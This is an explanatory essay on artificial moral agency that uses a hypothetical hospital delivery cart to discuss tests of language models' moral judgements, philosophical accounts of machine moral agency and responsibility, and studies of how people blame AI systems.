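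The researchers asked six models three questions about these scenarios. The models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and none of the six dates from 2026. Each combination of severity and closeness had 27 versions, which brought the number of prompts to 1,296.

| Question | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Above 0.9 |
| Do people report it? | About 0.5 |
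| Do you report it? | Above 0.9 |

In one scenario, the witness's best friend breaks into a home and steals the valuables. The model o3-mini answered that reporting this was right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. But it predicted that people wouldn't report it, out of loyalty. Across the models, the culprit's closeness to the witness had much more effect on these predictions of what people do than on the other two answers.

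The paper calls this pattern an inconsistency, but there is no contradiction in thinking that people often fail to do what is right. Predicting that they will protect a friend may even show a good understanding of human behaviour. It is less clear whether the predictions are accurate. The researchers compared them with four human annotators' answers on 80 scenarios and found strong correlations. But the paper describes the annotators as deciding whether each case *should* be reported, not whether people do report it. It also gives conflicting accounts of how many times the researchers ran each prompt, and two figures for the average error, 0.227 and 0.254.

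The main limitation for testing the layers is that all three questions show only what the model says. When asked "Do you report it?", the model could only state an intention, because it had no means of reporting anything. Its answers to the first and third questions might match closely because a decision layer follows its moral judgement, or because it is repeating the same norm.

### A system that does what it calls wrong

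To find out whether a system's judgements guide its conduct, an assessor has to record both in the same scenarios. Suppose a system calls an act wrong in 90 of 100 scenarios and does it in 40 of the 100. At most 10 of those 40 can be scenarios in which it didn't call the act wrong, so it must have done the act in at least 30 scenarios in which it called the act wrong.

This is a dissociation, in which a system shows one layer but lacks or fails to use another. The totals don't show how much the judgements and the conduct differ, because several patterns could produce them.

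| Acts done among the 90 it calls wrong | Acts done among the other 10 | Effect of the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (33%) | 10 (100%) | The system does the act far less often when it calls it wrong |
| 36 (40%) | 4 (40%) | None visible |
| 40 (44%) | 0 (0%) | The system does the act only when it calls it wrong |

In the first pattern, the judgement seems to restrain the system, though not enough. In the second, it has no apparent effect on what the system does. The totals of 90 and 40 don't show this difference, so a test report should give the paired counts too.

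The 30 acts also don't prove that the decision layer is missing. Every option in some scenarios may be wrong, and a system that picks the least bad one is working correctly. The assessor should therefore ask for a verdict on each option, and count only the cases in which the system passed over an option it judged acceptable. In those cases, the system may rank speed above morality, its judgement may never reach the part that chooses, or it may have chosen well but its motors failed to carry out the command.

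The 90 verdicts also need checking, because a program that printed "wrong" nine times out of ten, whatever the scenario, would produce the same total. A system has shown that it can interpret conduct only if it also passes a test like the one with the porter.

The same arithmetic applies to a smaller experiment in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, which tested four variants of the open model OLMo. One variant answered that reporting was right in about 84 per cent of scenarios but that it would report in only 53 per cent. In at least 31 per cent of scenarios, it therefore endorsed reporting but declined to report. This is a weaker conflict than choosing an act it has labelled wrong, because someone can think it right to report a friend without thinking it wrong to stay silent.

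A system's judgements can also be inconsistent with one another. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study of two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, whose stated abstract values barely correlated with their judgements of concrete cases. The mismatch lies within the interpretation layer, so it doesn't show whether either model would have acted on its judgements.

The reverse case, conduct without judgement, is easier to find. Headleand's Vessels, for example, make room for others without judging anything. Together, the two kinds of case are good evidence that conduct and judgement are separate capacities.

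Engineers with access to the cart's software can also change its judgement from "wrong" to "acceptable", leave everything else alone and rerun the scenario in a simulator. If the cart's choice changes, the judgement was influencing it. If the choice stays the same across many scenarios, the judgement probably isn't connected to it, and improving the cart's moral vocabulary won't make the cart safer.

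## Deciding whether such a system is a moral agent

Suppose the hospital cart passes every test. It stops for patients, works out correctly who hurt whom, and weighs the blood delivery against the needs of the patient on the floor. Its manufacturer wants to call it a moral agent. The engineers have built every capacity they planned, so the remaining dispute is whether moral agency requires anything else.

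Those who deny that such a system is a moral agent usually say that it lacks consciousness, intentions or autonomy. Some philosophers think it lacks nothing that moral agency requires, and others think the question is a bad one. The answer matters in practice because a hospital that accepts the cart as a moral agent may be tempted to blame the cart instead of itself.

### Himma's argument from consciousness

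Besides the ability to deliberate, Himma requires a moral agent to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Choosing freely means at least being the direct cause of what one does, which rules out someone acting under a drug that makes them uncontrollably angry. Knowing right from wrong takes four abilities:

- forming and using moral concepts, such as "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, for example that it is wrong to harm people intentionally if they have done nothing to warrant it
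- identifying the facts that make one rule relevant and another irrelevant
- applying a rule correctly in clear cases, such as seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

A cart with a good interpretation layer could have something like all four. Its decision layer would do at least a rough version of the deliberation. The cart would also be the direct cause of its behaviour, as long as its decision layer, rather than the dispatch software, chose the action.

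His case against machines therefore depends on the further claim that these capacities presuppose consciousness. To support it, he argues that moral agents are accountable for what they do, and that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

That premise is plausible for punishment, which works partly by being unpleasant, but less so for praise. People still praise nurses who died a century ago and can no longer feel pride, although Himma could reply that they could feel it when they acted.

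### Moral agency without experience

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies to this kind of argument one capacity at a time. She defines a moral agent, roughly, as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. She argues that it does not need phenomenal consciousness (experiences that feel like something from the inside) but does need access consciousness, which means that information in one part of the system is available to its memory and reasoning. For a cart this is an engineering requirement, and the cart would not meet it if its record of an injury never left the camera module.

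Semler begins with intentional action, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. She argues that none of these has to involve a feeling. A traveller can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport for Zurich because of that belief, without any sensation of believing it.

Moral concepts are harder, and pain is probably the hardest of them. A machine that has never felt pain lacks part of the concept. But it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone without them to a blind person who identifies colours with a device but can't grasp why a colour calms people. Semler replies that the blind person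 still has the concept of red, and can learn which colours calm people and why.

In her account, an agent that responds to moral reasons has to notice a morally relevant feature, treat it as counting for or against an action, and change its decision when the reasons change. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, someone may know that causing pain counts against an action but be poor at recognising pain in people's faces.

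Semler borrows a list of the abilities involved in moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. It includes following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining this in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities seems to require experience, and an assessor could test for all of them.

Semler's argument works only if the capacities consist entirely of such abilities. Someone who thinks understanding cruelty includes being moved by it will say Hills's list leaves something out. Semler also uses the "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but experiences nothing. Philosophers stipulate that the zombie uses moral concepts as well as people do, so the example can't show that engineers could build one. She doesn't claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts, and she accepts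 that feelings help people notice moral problems quickly. A machine without feelings would need another way to do that.

Her answer to Himma's premise is more convincing. She concedes that praise meant to make the agent happy would be out of place with a nonconscious machine, but she thinks the machine still deserves praise if it helps a stranger because helping is right. Deserving praise does seem to be different from enjoying it. If so, Himma has shown that some ways of responding to a machine are pointless, but not that it can't be a moral agent.

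### Whose intentions, and whose values

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are part of morality without being moral agents. In her view they have no mental states, and even if people describe them as having some, they lack the intentions to act that arise from an agent's freedom. Their purposes come from the people who design and use them, so she would evaluate the designer, the machine and the user together. On this view, the cart's plan to wait with a patient is an extension of its designers' plans.

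Semler uses a less demanding notion of intention, something like having a plan and working out how to carry it out. A cart could have intentions in that sense. Semler and Johnson disagree about where a plan must come from to count as the agent's own.

In the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) puts the same worry in terms of autonomy. Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons and be generally responsible for its actions, which requires both awareness of their relevant consequences and control over them. Having intentional states is the easiest of these conditions to meet. Many philosophers attribute beliefs and goals to a company because its internal workings play the right roles, and Gudmunsen argues that many artificial systems already qualify in the same way.

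Gudmunsen doesn't require consciousness for moral agency, arguing that people competently recognise moral agents without knowing whether anyone else is conscious. One objection is that people arguably do know that other humans are conscious. Another is that a concept can have conditions nobody can check. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain. That answers the first objection but raises another, since people have much less practice at recognising non-human moral agents and may not be competent at it.

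In Gudmunsen's view, the main difficulty for machines is responding to moral reasons while also being autonomous. A system that responds to moral reasons by relying on someone else's moral judgement is deferring to that person and isn't responsible. Dargasz's simulated rescuer, which learned its rules from a moral judge, looks like a clear example. Gudmunsen thinks that designed systems generally lack autonomy, although some kinds of design might avoid the problem, and that the most promising route is to let artificial agents evolve.

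This argument rests on the premise that values built in by someone else aren't one's own. Children are a difficult case for this premise because they get most of their values from other people. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, even says that people program one another through praise and blame. A defender of the premise could reply that adults can question what they learned as children. By that standard, a cart that could revise its own ranking of blood deliveries and injured patients would be closer to autonomy than one that couldn't. But ward staff would no longer know which ranking it was using, which would make it harder to approve and give the hospital good reason to withhold the autonomy that Gudmunsen says is missing.

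### Responsibility as reliable conduct

Gogoshin starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose essay "Freedom and Resentment" led many philosophers to think of responsible agents as fitting targets for responses such as resentment, gratitude and blame. Gogoshin argues that these responses can track little beyond behaviour, because onlookers can't observe anyone's reasons and seldom ask why someone did the right thing. When people do explain themselves, they often invent the reasons afterwards. Someone who helps only to impress bystanders therefore tends to get the same praise as someone who sincerely wants to help.

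The responses also train people. Gogoshin imagines a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment stings, which gives the man a reason to keep his next promise. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out why the man didn't come, so the resentment isn't what made it wrong.

Gogoshin concludes from this that a morally responsible agent is one with the capacity to behave reliably as the norms of its social environment require. Humans need to be sensitive to praise and blame to develop this capacity, whereas a machine could have it by design. A robot that reliably followed moral rules would therefore be morally responsible, and a member of the moral community as Strawson's followers understand it. Gogoshin leaves engineers to find out whether such a robot can be built, and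 doesn't claim that it would have the rights people have. Gogoshin calls the higher level of acting directly for moral reasons "moral autonomy", and doubts that all humans reach it.

Blaming such a robot would still be unsatisfying, because it couldn't feel guilty and nobody could meaningfully forgive it. Gogoshin replies that an agent can be responsible without being a suitable target for active blame. Some humans can't make amends either, for instance because of addiction or mental disorder. Gogoshin proposes institutions that would take responsibility on behalf of such people and help those they have wronged, and would have these institutions cover robots too. In a hospital this might mean a compensation fund and a named person who deals with complaints.

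The argument does not close the gap between what people can observe and what they are trying to find out. When people on a hospital ward learn that a porter's trolley had faulty brakes, they blame the porter less, although the collision was the same. Gogoshin accepts that people look into motives after wrongdoing, but says that this mainly affects punishment, not the first reaction. But if people correct their first reaction when they learn about motives, they are surely tracking more than conduct.

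The view also has an odd result for accident investigators. If responsibility requires a capacity for reliable good conduct, a cart that keeps hitting patients isn't responsible for hitting them. Gogoshin accepts the same conclusion about adults who consistently break moral norms. In a narrow enough job, a machine with only the behaviour layer might qualify as responsible. Gogoshin suggests that anyone who objects to admitting robots to the moral community could add another condition, such as sentience.

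Daniel Tigard's approach, which Gogoshin also describes, fits a layered machine better because it separates several kinds of responsibility. Attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability its evaluative judgements, and accountability its regard for others. A cart that could defend its judgement about the blood might be answerable without being accountable. This sense of accountability is more demanding than Floridi and Sanders's.

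### Artificial persons

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) require more than Gogoshin does, but not consciousness. Their subject is personhood, which goes beyond moral agency because it includes having claims on a society's institutions. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's conception of a person, which requires two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, meaning the ability to understand, apply and be moved to act from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

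Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read the sense of justice broadly, as "normative competence", the capacity to form judgements and limit one's actions in the light of a wide range of moral norms. A machine with good interpretation and decision layers would have much of this capacity. But Rawls also wanted citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. This sounds like a requirement about motives, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar interpret it as a requirement of robustness. Rawls was worried about citizens who cooperate while it benefits them and defect once the balance of power shifts. An assessor could test a machine for the same weakness by putting it in the majority for one vote and the minority for another, and checking whether it applies the same principles both times.

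A speed limiter on a cart's motor is extremely robust too, but it isn't committed to anything. Robustness can count as commitment only in a system that also understands and applies the principles, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require. Critics may still insist that a motive is more than a stable disposition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply, much as Coeckelbergh does, that nobody can verify human motives either, and they cite Kant's view that people can't be certain even of their own. This is a fair reason not to demand proof from machines alone, but it doesn't show that motives don't matter.

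Nothing in the three layers corresponds to a conception of one's own good. The cart can deliver blood without any view of what would make its existence go well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a non-sentient system could have such a view. It might aim to learn as much as it can or to help the needy, just as an artist can care about the work and not about being happy. A sceptic will say that this is like asking what is good for a spreadsheet. They reply that the objection assumes that only feelings can make things go better or worse for someone. Reasonable people dispute that assumption, and Rawls designed his conception to avoid disputed doctrines. The reply will do little to persuade someone who doesn't share Rawls's reasons for avoiding them.

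The powers also have to last. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that a language model could be a person if it ran for only a few minutes, even if it were sentient. They expect any candidate for personhood to need memory and stable commitments.

They don't think current systems have either power, and they expect artificial persons to appear only if developers deliberately design for both. In their view, language models can analyse moral questions well but can't yet turn that understanding into wise action, and are "deeply inconstant". Libert and colleagues found that rewording a scenario could reverse a model's choice, which supports this view.

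If that happened, they would prefer to rethink what humans and artificial persons owe each other rather than simply give machines the same rights as humans. For example, "one person, one vote" is unworkable if a system can copy itself and merge the copies again. In 2023, Lazar himself argued instead for rejecting Rawls's conception because it can't exclude artificial persons.

### Roles and delegation

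In a 2020 paper that Gogoshin summarises, Behdadi and Munthe propose asking which machines should become part of society, and to what extent, instead of whether machines are moral agents. They think the two sides of the moral agency debate, one looking for traditional features such as consciousness and the other for functions, are confused about their concepts and impossible to reconcile.

A hospital can make more progress with that question. It can look at the cart's record and the harm a mistake could do, and decide whether the cart may leave an injured patient without asking a nurse, or work at night when few staff are around. But some roles require someone to answer for a decision, and the hospital has to know who that is before it gives the role to a machine.

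Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, argues that moral responsibility always lies with the people who design machines and delegate authority to them. He compares modern AI with older stories such as those of Talos, an automated guardian in Greek myth with a single point of failure, and the Golem, a protector in Jewish folklore that people could override. He examines what authority people delegated in each case, its limits, how they could interrupt the agent, and where it failed. For the cart, this means writing down when it may leave a patient, fitting a stop button that a nurse can reach, and recording who approved both.

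His claim that machines aren't moral agents follows largely from his definitions. He ties moral agency to intentional action grounded in normative understanding and accountability, and he treats a machine's goals as products of programming or training. Semler and Gudmunsen would dispute how much these definitions rule out.

The claim about responsibility doesn't depend on those definitions. If a manager sends an untrained porter to move a patient and the porter drops him, the manager is responsible even though the porter is a moral agent. Similarly, a hospital would still be responsible for what it authorised if its cart turned out to be a moral agent. Radanliev acknowledges that opaque systems and limited control make responsibility harder to assign. This difficulty is a reason to assign it before the cart starts work.

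### How people blame machines

People already blame machines, whether or not philosophers decide that machines are moral agents. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, ran three experiments with 626 participants in total. In the first, 195 undergraduates read about a runaway trolley that either a railway worker or an AI program could divert from five people towards one. Some read that the agent diverted the trolley and others that it did nothing, and all rated the agent's behaviour on 100-point scales.

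The AI program received an average of 43.97 points of blame and the railway worker 31.63. Participants also rated the program's behaviour as less moral, at 53.13 against 61.68. Whether the agent had diverted the trolley made no significant difference. Participants did not rate the program's behaviour as significantly more wrong or less permissible, so they seem to have blamed it more because it was an AI making such a decision at all. The type of agent had a modest effect, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in blame.

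The second experiment, with 194 undergraduates, used the footbridge version, where saving the five means pushing someone off. This time the type of agent did not significantly affect how moral or wrong the behaviour seemed, but the action did. On average, participants rated the wrongness of pushing at 64.66 and of doing nothing at 39.35. In the third experiment, participants read both dilemmas, and the results followed the same pattern.

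Zhang and colleagues discuss earlier studies with conflicting results. In work by Malle and others, people considered it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. They blamed humans much more for acting than for not acting, but blamed robots almost equally for both. Komatsu and others found no difference between judgements of wrongness for humans and for robots.

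Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, measured moral agency more directly. Participants read about a crash in which either a human driver or a driving system had to decide whom to sacrifice. They rated how much moral agency the decision-maker seemed to have and, both before and after learning the outcome, how permissible it was for that decision-maker to decide. The first experiment (254 participants) involved sacrificing a pedestrian, and the second (269 participants) involved sacrificing the driver. In both, people preferred to leave the decision to a human. Ratings of moral agency varied more in the second experiment, where participants who saw more moral agency in the decision-maker were also less likely to lower their permissibility rating after learning the outcome.

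The participants in these studies judged short descriptions, and no machine decided anything, so their ratings are evidence about observers and can't show whether any real system has moral agency. The footbridge story doesn't make clear how an AI program would push someone. Still, a hospital should expect patients to blame its cart after an accident, perhaps more than they would blame a porter. Radanliev warns that crediting machines with moral agency weakens scrutiny of the people who built and deployed them, and blaming the cart could easily have that effect.

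### Whether anyone should build them

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents, such as preventing harm, earning public trust and understanding human morality better. They found these reasons unconvincing and argued that companies should stop developing such machines for sale until someone supplies better ones. In a joint response in 2019, a group of machine ethicists and commentators led by Adam Poulsen disagreed among themselves about several of the reasons, but all thought the scientific study of such machines had considerable value. Gudmunsen adds that artificial agents with values of their own could expose biases that all humans share, which is a reason to build a few for research but hardly a reason to use them on a hospital ward. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think society should decide whether to create systems that might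 become persons before anyone creates them, because society would owe them respect once they existed. A hospital buying a cart has a simpler decision. It can ask whether moral reasoning would make the cart safer than a low speed limit and a call button would, and in many corridors it probably wouldn't.

### What a manufacturer may claim

The evidence for each layer supports some descriptions of the cart and not others. The figures in the table are invented.

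| Layer | A claim the evidence could support | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | "In the east corridor in March, the cart stayed within the agreed speed limit near people." | "The cart is careful." |
| Interpretation | "In 200 staged incidents, it identified the injured person 188 times, and its verdicts changed when the cause or the intention did." | "The cart understands suffering." |
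| Decision | "Its choices changed with the severity of the injury and the urgency of the delivery, including in cases its designers had not foreseen." | "The cart cares about patients." |

A cart that fits all three descriptions is an artificial moral agent in the engineers' sense. A manufacturer that calls it simply a moral agent should name the account it is relying on, because the same cart could qualify under Gogoshin's account but not Himma's. The manufacturer should be even more careful about calling the cart "responsible", and whatever it says, the contract should name the people who are accountable for what the cart does.
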